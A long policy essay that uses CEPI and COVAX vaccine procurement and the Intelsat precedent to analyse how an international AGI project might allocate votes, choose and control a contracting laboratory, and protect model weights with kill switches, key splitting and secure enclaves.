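CEPI normally invites applications for vaccines against particular diseases and has experts review them. By March 2019 it was on its third call for applications, which offered $48 million for up to eight projects, according to Health Policy Watch's *CEPI board reaffirms commitment to safeguard access to new vaccines*.

CEPI had no time to hold a contest in January 2020. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January, and by 23 January CEPI had started three vaccine programmes, according to Halabi, Gostin and colleagues (2023), in *The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI)*. There were then 581 confirmed cases worldwide. Earlier contracts made this speed possible. For example, CEPI extended a 2019 agreement with CureVac, and Oxford University adapted a vaccine design that CEPI had already supported for another coronavirus.

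Later, a committee with industry experience recommended which candidates COVAX should fund and which it should continue supporting. CEPI, Gavi and WHO remained responsible for the decisions, as Glassman, Viehbacher and colleagues explain.

According to Gavi, CEPI wanted at least three safe and effective vaccines, so it had to fund many more than three candidates. If nine candidates each had an independent one-in-five chance of success, the chance that at least three would succeed would be only about a quarter. If each had an even chance, it would be 91%.

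By November 2020 CEPI had put about $1.1 billion into nine vaccine candidates, nearly all of it into three. *Covax's Choices* (2020), a report by the American consumer group Public Citizen, lists $388 million for Novavax, $384 million for Oxford and its partner AstraZeneca, and $328 million for Clover, a Chinese firm. The other six candidates shared about $49 million.

The portfolio later grew, and Gavi's *Pandemic speed* puts its success rate at 50%, with seven vaccines approved in at least one country. That is a good record for choosing candidates, but it overstates CEPI's contribution. One of the seven was Moderna's, to which CEPI had given only about $1 million.

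The vaccine candidates also used four different technologies, which made it less likely that all of them would fail for the same reason. The leading AI developers train their models in broadly similar ways, so a safety fault in one model might well be present in the others. Funding three of these developers would therefore give an international body less protection.

### Paying before and after the result

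CEPI mostly paid for work in advance, which economists call push funding. Its larger contracts paid in stages, and a developer had to reach agreed results before it got the next payment. Gavi mainly used pull funding, which pays for a successful product. It signed advance purchase commitments, in which a buyer agrees to buy a set number of doses if a vaccine is approved.

Gavi signed its first such agreement in July 2020 with the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer. Gavi ordered 100 million doses at $3 each and paid half of the $300 million in advance so the company could build more capacity. Gavi did not yet have the money, so the Gates Foundation provided it. A second order in September had the same terms.

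This example uses that order's size and price, but the other figures are invented. Suppose the extra factory costs $150 million and must be ready before anyone knows whether the vaccine works. Making 100 million doses then costs another $150 million. The vaccine has a 50% chance of approval, and the company must break even on average.

| How the buyer pays | Cost if the vaccine works | Cost if it fails |
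|---|---|---|
| Grant for the factory, then doses at cost | $300 million | $150 million |
| Payment only for delivered doses | $450 million | Nothing |
| Purchase commitment, half paid in advance | $300 million | $150 million |

The buyer pays $225 million on average under each arrangement. If it pays only for delivered doses, it must offer $4.50 a dose, because half the time the company loses what it spent on the factory, and it has to earn that back the other half. A small company might go bankrupt before it could do so. Unlike the prepaid commitment, a grant alone leaves the company free to sell its doses to someone else.

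The Serum Institute could fill the order with either AstraZeneca's vaccine or Novavax's, whichever came to market first. If each had an independent 50% chance of reaching the market, the risk of getting neither would be 25%, compared with 50% for an order that depended on one vaccine.

COVAX's designers also planned a general promise to buy from any company that succeeded. An earlier such promise, for pneumococcal vaccines, had a $1.5 billion fund behind it and took years of legal work. COVAX never made the general promise, and Cooper and colleagues think this was reasonable in a pandemic. Gavi made promises to individual companies instead.

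These contracts depended on regulators who could judge from clinical trials whether a vaccine worked. Governments could not promise to pay for a safe AGI in the same way without a comparable test.

### Access terms and step-in rights

CEPI wanted its money to pay for access to vaccines as well as research. Halabi and colleagues read 28 of its contracts and found several terms that served this aim. Developers had to offer the doses that resulted from CEPI's funding to COVAX first. Some contracts set the price at cost plus a percentage, while others required lower prices for poorer countries. CEPI could also audit AstraZeneca to check that it kept its promise to make no profit during the pandemic.

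The strongest term was a step-in right that CEPI calls a public health licence. Public Citizen quotes the one in Novavax's contract. CEPI could use it only after a regulator had approved the vaccine, and only if one of these things had happened:

- Novavax refused extra work that CEPI asked for.
- Both sides agreed that Novavax could not do work it had taken on.
- Novavax broke the contract and did not put this right in time.
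- CEPI ended the contract for a reason such as insolvency or fraud.

Novavax then had to give another manufacturer its results, materials and technical help. If negotiations with a new manufacturer failed, CEPI could pick one without Novavax's approval. CureVac's contract also let CEPI step in if the vaccine cost more to make than public agencies considered affordable.

Halabi and colleagues describe no case in which CEPI used such a licence. The threat of using one may still have influenced companies, but CEPI would have found it hard to carry out. A new manufacturer needs the original developer's help as well as its patents, and Cooper and colleagues found that almost every capable firm was already busy making Covid-19 vaccines. Even with AstraZeneca's cooperation, Brazil's government invested about $350 million so that a public institute could make the company's vaccine.

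Novavax's terms would work poorly for AGI, because CEPI could not step in until a regulator had approved the product. Governments worried about an unsafe model would want to take over before it was released.

### The 2018 change of policy

CEPI's first access policy, from 2017, set out detailed requirements on prices and patents. In December 2018 its board replaced them with general principles and left the details to each contract. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity that had sat on CEPI's interim board, protested in an open letter in March 2019. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *exchange of letters between MSF and CEPI* (2019) reprints the letter and CEPI's answer.

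MSF argued that the new policy no longer guaranteed affordable vaccines and that the board had given in to the industry. It also objected that the more detailed guidance for staff would be secret. CEPI answered that its old requirements had "proved to be a barrier to many potential partners", and that its contracts would still be legally binding and could still set prices. Devex's *Battle over CEPI's access to vaccines policy deepens* quotes MSF adviser Katy Athersuch, who complained that a two-page CEPI paper contained "zero detail".

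The pandemic gave some support to both sides. A Georgetown University review commissioned by CEPI (2022) found that CEPI got its best access terms from universities and small, new companies. Halabi and colleagues report that large firms such as Pfizer, Merck and Sanofi saw more promise in deals with rich governments, which attached fewer conditions. Stricter rules would probably have put off even more developers.

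But the flexible policy also allowed weak contracts. Public Citizen thought Moderna appeared to be violating CEPI's principle that vaccines should go first to the people who need them, regardless of their ability to pay. Some people at CEPI told the Georgetown team they thought CEPI could have demanded modest concessions even in its earliest Covid-19 contracts. MSF also had a point about secrecy, since Public Citizen could obtain only two of the contracts, both with parts blacked out.

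Novavax and CureVac both signed contracts with strong terms after the policy changed. Novavax signed in 2020. CureVac signed its contract, which included the price trigger, in February 2019, although the two sides had probably negotiated much of it under the old rules.

The leading AI developers are more like Pfizer than Novavax, because they have plenty of money and other customers. An international body might therefore have to choose a weaker developer if it wants strong terms.

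### India's export ban

COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021. It delivered just under 1 billion, most of them late in the year. About half were donations, mainly from governments that had ordered too many, which the original plan had not provided for. COVAX's own purchases supplied about a quarter of the target.

COVAX still supplied 79% of the vaccines that reached its low-income participants that year. When it closed at the end of 2023, it had shipped 1.98 billion doses and had bought 53% of them, according to RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025).

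A host state caused COVAX's worst shortage. COVAX had expected 64% of its doses in the first five months of 2021 to come from the Serum Institute of India. In April, during a deadly second wave of Covid-19, the Indian government halted vaccine exports. Most of the company's output that year stayed in India, including doses made with capacity that Gavi had helped pay for.

A stricter contract with the Serum Institute would not have solved this, because the company could not export against its government's orders. A treaty with India might have helped, though a government with a deadly outbreak at home would have been tempted to break it. COVAX could have ordered more from other countries. Its other early suppliers were AstraZeneca, with 30% of the expected doses, and Pfizer, with 6%. Cooper and colleagues doubt that anyone else could have offered as much as the Serum Institute. They consider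 relying on it so heavily a reasonable risk, although some people had warned of an export ban.

A project that relied on an American developer would run the same risk, as the American restrictions on Anthropic's model in June 2026 suggest. The project's members could pay for most of the work and then find that the host state would not let the weights leave the country. They could reduce the risk by keeping a copy of the weights abroad from the start of training, if the host state agreed while it still needed their money.

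### Rival buyers and late money

Rich governments also reduced COVAX's supply by buying for themselves. By August 2020, when COVAX had a purchase contract only with the Serum Institute, the United States had deals with at least six developers that entitled it to 800 million doses. Britain ordered more than five doses per person. Some governments that supported a joint buyer were making separate and better offers to the same companies, which is the problem Bernheim and Whinston describe in theory.

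COVAX paid an estimated $6.75 for a dose of Pfizer's vaccine, while high-income countries paid an average of $20.85. This gave a company with too few doses an obvious reason to supply rich countries first. Many of the people Cooper and colleagues interviewed believed that this had happened, but no company has admitted it.

Gavi has blamed part of the shortfall on late funding. It began raising money for the poorer countries only in July 2020, and under its rules it could not sign binding contracts without money to back them. In the meantime, it signed non-binding letters with some companies.

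The evidence that this delayed deliveries is mixed. Some senior insiders told the evaluators that no finished deal had to wait for cash, while others disagreed. COVAX also didn't reach large agreements with Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson until months after it had substantial funds. Earlier money might have moved COVAX up the queue, but Cooper and colleagues doubt that it could have outbid rich countries.

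### Delivery dates and the Novavax dispute

Some of the trouble came from the contracts. Most of COVAX's purchase agreements gave delivery dates only as a guide, so it could do little when a company was late. The European Union, by contrast, took AstraZeneca to court over its deliveries.

COVAX might not have been able to get firm dates, because companies still learning to make a new product did not want to promise them. It could more plausibly have asked to see how each company ranked its customers. Disclosing this would burden an honest company very little, and Cooper and colleagues recommend making it a condition of future contracts. An AI developer could similarly be required to show how it divides its compute between a government project and its commercial products.

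The dispute with Novavax began after the shortage had ended. In May 2021 Gavi agreed to buy 350 million doses, with deliveries to start in the third quarter if regulators approved the vaccine (Gavi, 2021). It paid $700 million in advance, or $2 a dose. Half was due only after WHO listed the vaccine for emergency use, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Novavax, Gavi reach settlement in messy COVID vax dispute*.

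The listing came in December 2021, when COVAX was about to have more vaccine than it needed. By mid-November 2022, Gavi had ordered only about 2 million doses, according to MedCity News (2024). Novavax ended the contract because Gavi had not bought the doses it had promised to buy, and argued that it could keep the advance. Gavi replied that Novavax had broken the contract and demanded a refund.

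Gavi and Novavax settled in February 2024, before the arbitrators had held a hearing. NBC Chicago reports that Novavax agreed to pay up to $475 million, or less if Gavi took vaccines instead. Gavi could also draw on $225 million of vaccine credit if countries wanted the doses, according to BioPharma Dive. These sums add up to the whole advance, but Gavi would have to wait years for much of the cash, Novavax might not survive, and there was little demand for the vaccines.

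Gavi had protected itself better in other contracts. More than half of the supply it had secured was options, which it could decline to use. It also persuaded manufacturers to reduce its firm orders from 2.2 billion doses to 1.4 billion. RTI International could not tell whether this would make companies less willing to trust a similar buyer in the next pandemic.

An AI model can become outdated even faster than a Covid-19 vaccine, because a rival may release a better model within months. Governments that pay a developer in advance should therefore settle who bears the loss if the model works but arrives too late to be useful. They should also check that the developer could repay them.

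## Intelsat for AGI: members, votes and the choice of a laboratory

People who want governments to build AGI together often take the Manhattan Project or CERN as their model. Forethought's 2025 report argued that Intelsat should be a model too, because AGI, like satellites, would probably have mainly commercial uses. The report left the members, votes and enforcement of an AGI project for later work. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a Forethought note by the philosopher William MacAskill, fills in many of these details for a plan he calls "Intelsat for AGI", and adds a draft treaty in plain English.

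MacAskill presents the proposal as a tentative best guess and thinks its specifics are almost certainly off. He has become more hesitant about any international AGI project since writing the note, partly because he now thinks companies are more likely to make AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says the organisation does not currently plan to take most of this work further. But the proposal specifies shares, thresholds and a list of decisions, which makes it one of the few proposals for joint AGI development that are concrete enough to check.

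### Members, money and interim terms

The plan has nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, to improve the chances that China will join. Taiwan could buy shares later as "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a discount in return for chip factories. Leaving Taiwan out is awkward because the chip countries are included for their bargaining power, and Taiwan has at least as much as any of them.

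Other governments could join by buying shares and accepting the rules. Private investors, including companies worth more than $1 trillion, could buy shares too, but would have no votes.

A country that did not join could still be "in good standing" if it had neither trained very large models without permission nor attacked a member, for example by hacking. Such countries would receive some shares, restricted access to the project's models, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

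The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries in good standing would get 10%, half of it divided equally and half in proportion to population. The remaining 23% would go on sale in stages to pay for successive training runs.

Founders would invest in proportion to their shares. Countries in good standing seem to get their shares free, so the investors, who would hold 90% of the equity, would have to cover all the costs. If every investor paid the same price per share, the United States would pay about 58% of the total.

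The size of that bill is very uncertain. MacAskill writes that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and he doubts that governments would put that much into one project, let alone $10 trillion. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives much lower projections. In 2028 the leading run would cost $6.6 billion, on a computer cluster worth $20.6 billion. A run ten times larger would then cost $66 billion and need a cluster worth about $200 billion, of which the United States would pay nearly $120 billion. These projections may be too low, since OpenAI alone is spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Even so, the plan looks affordable if governments start soon, and much less so if they wait until 2030.

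The treaty would be temporary, like the Intelsat agreement of 1964. Members would settle permanent terms within five years of the first AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first AGI project could become something like a world government, so its founding terms should be explicitly temporary.

In the 1960s everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans could accept poor terms and wait for better ones. With AGI the lead might grow, and Forethought recognises that this could make the United States less willing to promise new terms later. The allies should worry too, because five years after AGI they could be bargaining with a country that no longer needed their chips or researchers. They would do better to fix a date for new talks before AGI arrives. They should also agree on what happens if the talks fail,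 which the draft leaves open. Otherwise the temporary terms might continue, as Intelsat's did.

### Counting the votes

Votes would be in proportion to equity. Under the draft treaty, ordinary decisions need a majority of the votes, which the United States would have, so it could make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. These decisions include choosing the laboratory that gets the contract, limiting the model's goals, deciding when to deploy the model or release its weights, determining which countries are in good standing, and changing the treaty.

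If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 points for a major decision, or 31% of the 48 points held by others. At Intelsat in 1964, it needed another 12.5 points, or 32% of the 39 held by others. The allies would therefore have almost the same leverage as they had then.

The nine founders together hold 67%, a third of a percentage point more than they need. They could outvote everyone else even if China bought all the shares on sale. But the eight smaller founders average only 1.9 points each, so if almost any one of them voted against the others, the rest would need votes from outside the group.

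Shares held by private investors carry no votes, and this changes the result. If private investors hold *x* points, the American share of the votes is

52 / (100 − *x*)

which reaches two thirds when *x* = 22. So if companies and individuals bought 22 of the 23 points on sale, the United States could take every major decision alone.

The draft is also unclear about whether countries in good standing could vote with their 10%. Its general rule ties votes to equity, but it lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only. If these countries cannot vote, private investors would need to buy only 12 percentage points to give the United States two thirds of the votes.

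| Shares on sale | American votes if countries in good standing vote (%) | American votes if they do not (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Governments buy all 23 points | 52.0 | 57.8 |
| Private investors buy 12, governments 11 | 59.1 | 66.7 |
| Private investors buy 22, governments 1 | 66.7 | 76.5 |
| Nobody has bought any yet | 67.5 | 77.6 |

The last row matters most for the choice of laboratory. Members would probably choose a laboratory before they sold many shares, since investors would want to know who would do the work. Unless unsold shares count towards the total, the United States would have more than two thirds of the votes at that point and could make the choice alone.

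In his summary of the proposal, MacAskill also requires at least two thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions, a condition the draft treaty omits. Founders would count equally under this condition, New Zealand as much as Japan. The United States would need the support of five of the other eight, however many shares private investors held, and any four founders could block its preferred laboratory.

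Without the condition, the allies' say over the most important decisions would depend on who happened to buy shares. They could also lose it permanently, because a country with two thirds of the votes could amend the treaty. MacAskill wants the voting on major decisions to put real limits on American power, so the omission is probably an oversight. Another remedy would be to copy Intelsat's 1964 rule, which tied the threshold to the largest member's share.

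The American government might refuse either remedy. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a similar partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, but thinks formal votes are unlikely. He expects the American government to consult its partners and then decide. The partners' main protection would be that they could leave and take their money and chips with them.

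### Criteria for choosing a laboratory

MacAskill mentions Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples of possible contractors, but gives no criteria for choosing among them and no procedure for bids. Intelsat had rules for comparing bids, and COMSAT evaluated the bids. An AGI body would need its own staff who could judge a developer, or it would have to rely on what the bidders told it.

Capability is the obvious first criterion, but a bidder's compute is a poor guide to it. Abecassis and colleagues think Meta has struggled to reach the frontier, despite plenty of compute and data, partly because it had too few leading researchers. If the project supplies the computers, the researchers matter even more. The body would need to know how many of a bidder's researchers would stay if they had to work under government rules.

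A safety record is harder to compare. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, also by MacAskill, suggests letting companies outside the project do large training runs if they are trusted and accept oversight, but gives no criteria for deciding which companies to trust. A body could, for example, compare how often developers have promised to test a model during training. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the figures from the companies' own safety policies. OpenAI's policy called for tests at every twofold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods), Anthropic's at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase.

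Over a hundredfold increase, OpenAI would test six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice. But frequent tests can still be weak, and a company can rewrite its own policy. The body should therefore write a testing schedule into the contract and give bidders little credit for past promises.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends that governments use procurement terms to make developers share what their models can do, what behaviour they train into them, and how they use their compute. An international body could ask every bidder for the same information before choosing a laboratory, and reject any that refused.

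Security is a poor way to rank the bidders, because all of them would probably fall short. Belfield wrote that in 2024 no company had reached level three on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, the level that should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. Belfield says the top levels could involve windowless secure rooms, a ban on personal devices, and vetting of employees' finances and private lives. These measures would slow research and drive some staff away. The body could require bidders to accept them and have member governments help the winner comply.

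The body would also need to know who owns each bidder. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which is large enough to buy shares in the project. If it did, it would own part of its subsidiary's client. Amazon has an $8 billion stake in Anthropic, according to Abecassis and colleagues, and also rents out computers, so it could profit from the contract both as an investor and as a supplier. The seabed contracts suggest a further term requiring the body's approval for any change of owner.

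Member governments would probably care most about which state hosts the laboratory, but this is where they have the least choice. American companies own all three laboratories MacAskill mentions. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, which might make Britain prefer it, but the US government could still put pressure on Alphabet, its parent company. Mistral, the best-known European developer, is in France, which is not a founder.

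Some of these criteria work better as minimum standards than as ways to rank bidders. A body could first exclude bidders that refuse to follow the security rules, make the disclosures or give it a say over new owners. It could then compare the remaining bidders' researchers and safety work. Ranking them mainly by their models' test scores would encourage the kind of race that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

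### One contractor or several

Belfield favours one lead contractor, as in the programme that built the F-35 fighter aircraft. Lockheed Martin led the work, and firms from partner countries competed for subcontracts. The partner countries were divided into three tiers, which reflected what they paid, how much technology they received and how soon they got the aircraft. A similar arrangement for AGI would give allied firms a share of the work, which Intelsat mostly failed to do. Belfield admits that the F-35 became notorious for its delays and cost overruns.

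The size of the training runs also favours one contractor. MacAskill wants the project to fund runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. If three developers split a budget for a threefold run, each would get a run no larger than it could have had anyway. With a tenfold budget, each would get a run only about 3.3 times the usual size.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one Western project with several, and much of the argument also applies to contractors. A single project has fewer security systems for a thief to break into, but it is a more valuable target and might attract more serious attacks. With several projects, each has rivals who understand the technology and benefit from exposing the project's mistakes. Those rivals might also notice a model secretly trained to serve one person or group, which an outsider could easily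 miss. Forethought recommends for similar reasons that governments buy military AI from more than one provider. AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario from July 2026, goes much further and would let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier.

A body could also hire one developer to train the model and let other firms sell it. Forethought suggests that many companies could adapt a single project's models and compete for customers. In Belfield's version, a licensed firm or public agency in each member country could do this. Customers would benefit from competition, and every ally would have a company that stood to gain from the project.

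This arrangement seems better than hiring several full contractors, but it does not help if the developer training the model does badly. The sellers would know how to adapt a finished model, but few could train the next one. The body would still need to pay a second developer to follow the training closely and check the results. That firm could also offer informed criticism, which a single contractor would otherwise escape.

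### What would attract a company

A developer would get a much larger training run than it could fund alone. MacAskill wants large runs mainly so that the project has a big enough lead to slow down at dangerous moments. He accepts that large runs would bring AGI sooner, but thinks more control over its development would be worth it.

A developer that refused the contract would fall behind the winner and face limits from members on the size of its training runs. Only members could buy the best chips. Under Belfield's plan, chipmakers would sell their best chips first, and perhaps eventually only, to the joint project. So a company might join mainly because its prospects outside had become poor.

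The commercial reward is much less certain. The project would own the models and everything else it produced. Members could give a company the right to sell them, but this is another major decision that needs two thirds of the votes. A company could therefore build AGI for a fee without getting the right to sell it, so any well-advised developer would want this settled before signing.

Belfield thinks companies would take part willingly only if they could profit from frontier AI, because their executives hold much of their wealth in company shares. He thinks nationalisation very unlikely, since buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would meet strong legal and political opposition.

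Forethought proposes a gentler arrangement for companies, in which the project would have a monopoly only on large models with dangerous abilities, above all the ability to automate AI research. Companies could keep building and selling other advanced models, and could also buy shares in the project. Industry would probably find this easier to accept, but it would be hard to enforce because the skills that make a model good at programming also make it useful for AI research. MacAskill acknowledges that a buyer might also be able to add the forbidden abilities later.

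### What would attract the United States and its allies

The United States could build AGI without an international project, so the plan has to give it a reason to join. Allies would share the costs, and they could promise American buyers priority for chips and chipmaking machines. MacAskill also expects some researchers to prefer an international project to an American one. The United States would keep a majority of the votes throughout.

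The allies could also make threats. The Netherlands could withhold the machines of ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking equipment, and others could close their markets to American AI or start a rival project. MacAskill wants a small group of democracies to agree among themselves first so they can bargain together. He thinks their threats need not be very believable, because they would be asking for so little.

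Abecassis and colleagues argue that a rival project could work. They estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. But of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the allies' strength, since it includes people who left years ago and may not want to return. The European Union also plans to have five data centres with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, or at least 500,000 in total. If each chip counts as one H100, that minimum is less than a third of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, though newer chips would count for more.

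Belfield sees a project without the United States as clearly second best for the allies. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American protection against China, and the United States could threaten to withdraw that protection. The rival project would give the allies some leverage in negotiations but would be hard for them to carry out.

The prospects for a joint project depend a lot on what American leaders believe about AI. If they expect it to matter about as much as electricity did, they will mainly want help with the costs. If they expect it to improve itself very quickly, both sides will take bigger risks to avoid being shut out. MacAskill thinks a joint project is more likely in the second case, but that this case is the less likely of the two.

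The allies have a simpler reason to join, which is that they will have no vote if the United States builds AGI alone. The plan offers them 15% of the equity and some say in major decisions. They would have less reason to pay for that equity if the United States could make those decisions without their votes, so the plan's appeal to them could depend on the missing rule on founders.

### How far the comparison with satellites holds

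Forethought discusses four differences between satellites and AGI, the first of which is market size. Satellite communications is worth about $23 billion a year, and AI already more than $600 billion. Forethought thinks larger gains could make agreement easier, because even a small share would be worth a great deal. But larger gains also give the United States more to lose by sharing, and the satellite case cannot show which effect would be stronger.

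AGI would also matter much more to armed forces than communications satellites did. Intelsat could remain commercial because the military built its own satellites. A military could hardly leave AGI to a commercial project, since the same system might plan both deliveries and cyberattacks. Forethought thinks the Intelsat model could still work with few members, or if only the founders had full technical access.

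Governments had more control over the satellite industry than they have over AI, where private companies own nearly all the chips and employ the people who know how to use them. An AGI body would therefore have to bargain much harder with its contractor than Intelsat did with Hughes.

The allies' position is stronger than in 1964, when Europe had no technology that the Americans needed, because the United States cannot now replace TSMC or ASML. Forethought expects the allies to get better terms as a result, but the talks to go more slowly. The advantage could be brief, because it would shrink if the United States built its own chip industry or once it owned enough chips to develop AGI.

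Buyers could also test a satellite far more easily than they could test an AGI for safety. Intelsat's history is therefore a better guide to dividing votes among governments than to choosing a laboratory.

### Bureaucracy, leaks and missing countries

MacAskill worries that an international project would be slow and badly run, and so might fall behind competitors or lose control of its AI. To avoid this, Forethought would give the allies real influence over only a few decisions and let the United States run everything else. This is convincing for daily work, and COMSAT's record as a single manager supports it. Votes on deployment would still be slow, but a main purpose of the plan is to give several governments a chance to object.

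Replacing a bad laboratory would be a bigger problem. Choosing a laboratory needs two thirds of the votes, and dismissing one presumably would too. If the founders' condition also applied, four founders could protect a failing laboratory. The body could avoid this by giving the laboratory a fixed-term contract, which would end unless members voted to renew it. COMSAT's contract under the permanent agreements had an end date of this kind.

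More members also means more people who could leak secrets. Belfield recalls Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who spied for the Soviet Union while working on the Manhattan Project, but several of the project's other spies were American. The United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with close allies. Belfield's plan would put the computers on American soil, guarded by American agencies. MacAskill would put half of them in other founding countries, which would protect the allies better but give thieves more targets. Members would not need to share as much as Intelsat's did, since a government can vote on a model without seeing how the developer trained it.

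The hardest objection to answer is that nine countries with less than a tenth of the world's people would control the project. MacAskill calls this unjust and defends it only as the most that the United States would probably accept. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also warns that a successful joint global project could become powerful compared with any single member state. Countries outside the project would have even less protection.

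The free shares would do little to change this. If every country outside the founding group were in good standing, India would get about 1% of the equity, roughly half the average for the eight smaller founders. It might have no vote, and it would have no board seat unless it bought more than 1% of the project. China would be in much the same position. Either country could buy more shares, but the founders could still outvote it or, with two thirds of the votes, refuse to let it join.

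## Intelsat for AGI: control of the contractor, the computers and the model

A vote in Intelsat for AGI has an effect only if the winners can enforce it. A company's staff would run the computers, half of which would be in the United States. MacAskill worries that the American government could take full control of the data centres once AGI exists, so his proposal includes physical and cryptographic safeguards as well as legal ones. The two most unusual, kill switches and split model weights, appear in his summary but not in his draft treaty.

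### Data centres in several countries

MacAskill proposes putting half of the computers in the United States because this makes the plan more attractive to Washington and because electricity is generally cheaper there and easier to expand. The other half would be in other founding countries, so the United States could not get all the computers by seizing the sites within its borders. If the eight other founders divided their half equally, each would host about 6% of the total, so none would gain much from seizing the computers it hosted.

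However, a data centre's location does not settle which government has authority over it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, explains that both the country where a data centre stands and the home country of the company operating it can claim authority. If Microsoft ran the project's site in Germany, the American government could still give Microsoft orders. To avoid this, the other founders would need operators of their own, which could be hard to find because American firms own most of the world's AI compute.

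Splitting the computers also complicates training, because the project would have to link sites across oceans to use all its chips for one run. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that startups have trained models across continents over ordinary internet connections, but only models with up to 10 billion weights, which is small by frontier standards. If the method doesn't scale, the project would have to train its largest models in one country, probably the United States, where the finished weights would first exist.

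### Kill switches

The leaders of all nine founding members would have access to the kill switches. MacAskill does not explain how the switches would work, which is an important omission.

The simplest kill switch cuts the power. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which include kill switches. They conclude that shutting down a whole facility remains reliable even when inspectors can't tell what its chips are doing. But someone at the site has to do it. New Zealand's prime minister could not cut the power to a building in Texas that American soldiers controlled. A command sent over the internet would fail too, because the soldiers could unplug the cable.

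An expiring licence would work better than a command to stop. Ansari describes a design with thousands of small circuits on each chip, all of which need a new cryptographic licence at regular intervals, or the chip stops working. A government that has seized a site can block a command to stop, but it can't forge a licence. If each licence lasted 30 days, the government could use the chips for at most 30 days. Shorter licences would give more protection against seizure, but a minor dispute or a lost message could then stop the project.

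No working prototype of such a chip exists. Ansari cites an estimate that the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. A project that started soon would have to rely on cutting the power.

Giving nine governments a switch also creates a risk that one will stop the project for no good reason. Suppose each founder's switch has a 2% chance per year of being used by mistake, in a quarrel, or by someone who has stolen its codes. The chance of this happening with at least one switch is 17% a year. If two founders had to act together, the chance would fall to about 1%, and any two worried allies could still stop the project.

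In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill admits that the United States might plausibly refuse to accept kill switches. He suggests a milder version in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the chips were divided in proportion to equity, the United States would own 78% and the other eight founders 22%. Destroying 22% would hurt the project but not stop it. To be able to stop it, the other founders would need to own a much larger fraction than they had paid for.

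### Splitting the key to the weights

If it is technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that no one could unlock the weights unless two thirds of the founders agreed. MacAskill mentions a method called Shamir's secret sharing. The easiest way to use it would be to encrypt the weights with a key, which is a very large number, and divide only the key among the founders.

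Suppose three founders want to share the secret number 7 so that any two of them can recover it. They choose a random number, here 3, and use it as the slope of a line:

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*, modulo 11

"Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The shares are the values of the line at 1, 2 and 3:

*f*(1) = 10

*f*(2) = 13, which becomes 2

*f*(3) = 16, which becomes 5

The secret is the line's value at 0. If the second and third founders combine their shares, they see that the line rises by 3 in one step, from 2 to 5. Going back two steps from 2 gives −4, which is 7 modulo 11. The first and second founders see a change from 10 to 2, which is −8, or 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from 10 gives 7. The first and third founders see a change of −5 over two steps, which is 6 modulo 11, or 3 per step, so they also get 7.

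A founder alone learns nothing about the secret. The one who holds 10 knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 10, and each of the 11 possible secrets has a slope that fits. Larger groups use a curve instead of a line. *NOMAI* (2026) gives the general form, a polynomial whose value at zero is the secret. A polynomial of degree five would let any six of nine founders recover the key.

Under this rule founders count equally, so six of them could unlock the model without the United States. An American government paying most of the costs might well object. The project could address this by splitting the key into two numbers that add up to it. The United States would hold the first number, and any five of the other eight founders could together recover the second. But the United States could then keep its allies from ever using the model.

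### When the model runs

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Priorities* that encryption protects a stored model, but a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to use them. The weights are also created on the machines that train the model, so whoever controls those machines may be able to copy the weights before the founders encrypt them.

Several computers can in principle run a model together without any of them seeing all the weights, but this is still far too slow. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that one early system took about five minutes to produce each token (a word or part of a word) with a model of 7 billion weights. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take about 42 hours. Later systems are still orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computing.

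A more practical option is a secure enclave, a part of the hardware that keeps data hidden from the machine's operator. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes Nvidia's version, which protects the weights in memory and as they move between chips in a multi-chip system. It also produces signed evidence of which software is running, so the founders could release the key only to machines running approved software. These protections would make it much harder for a dishonest employee to steal the weights.

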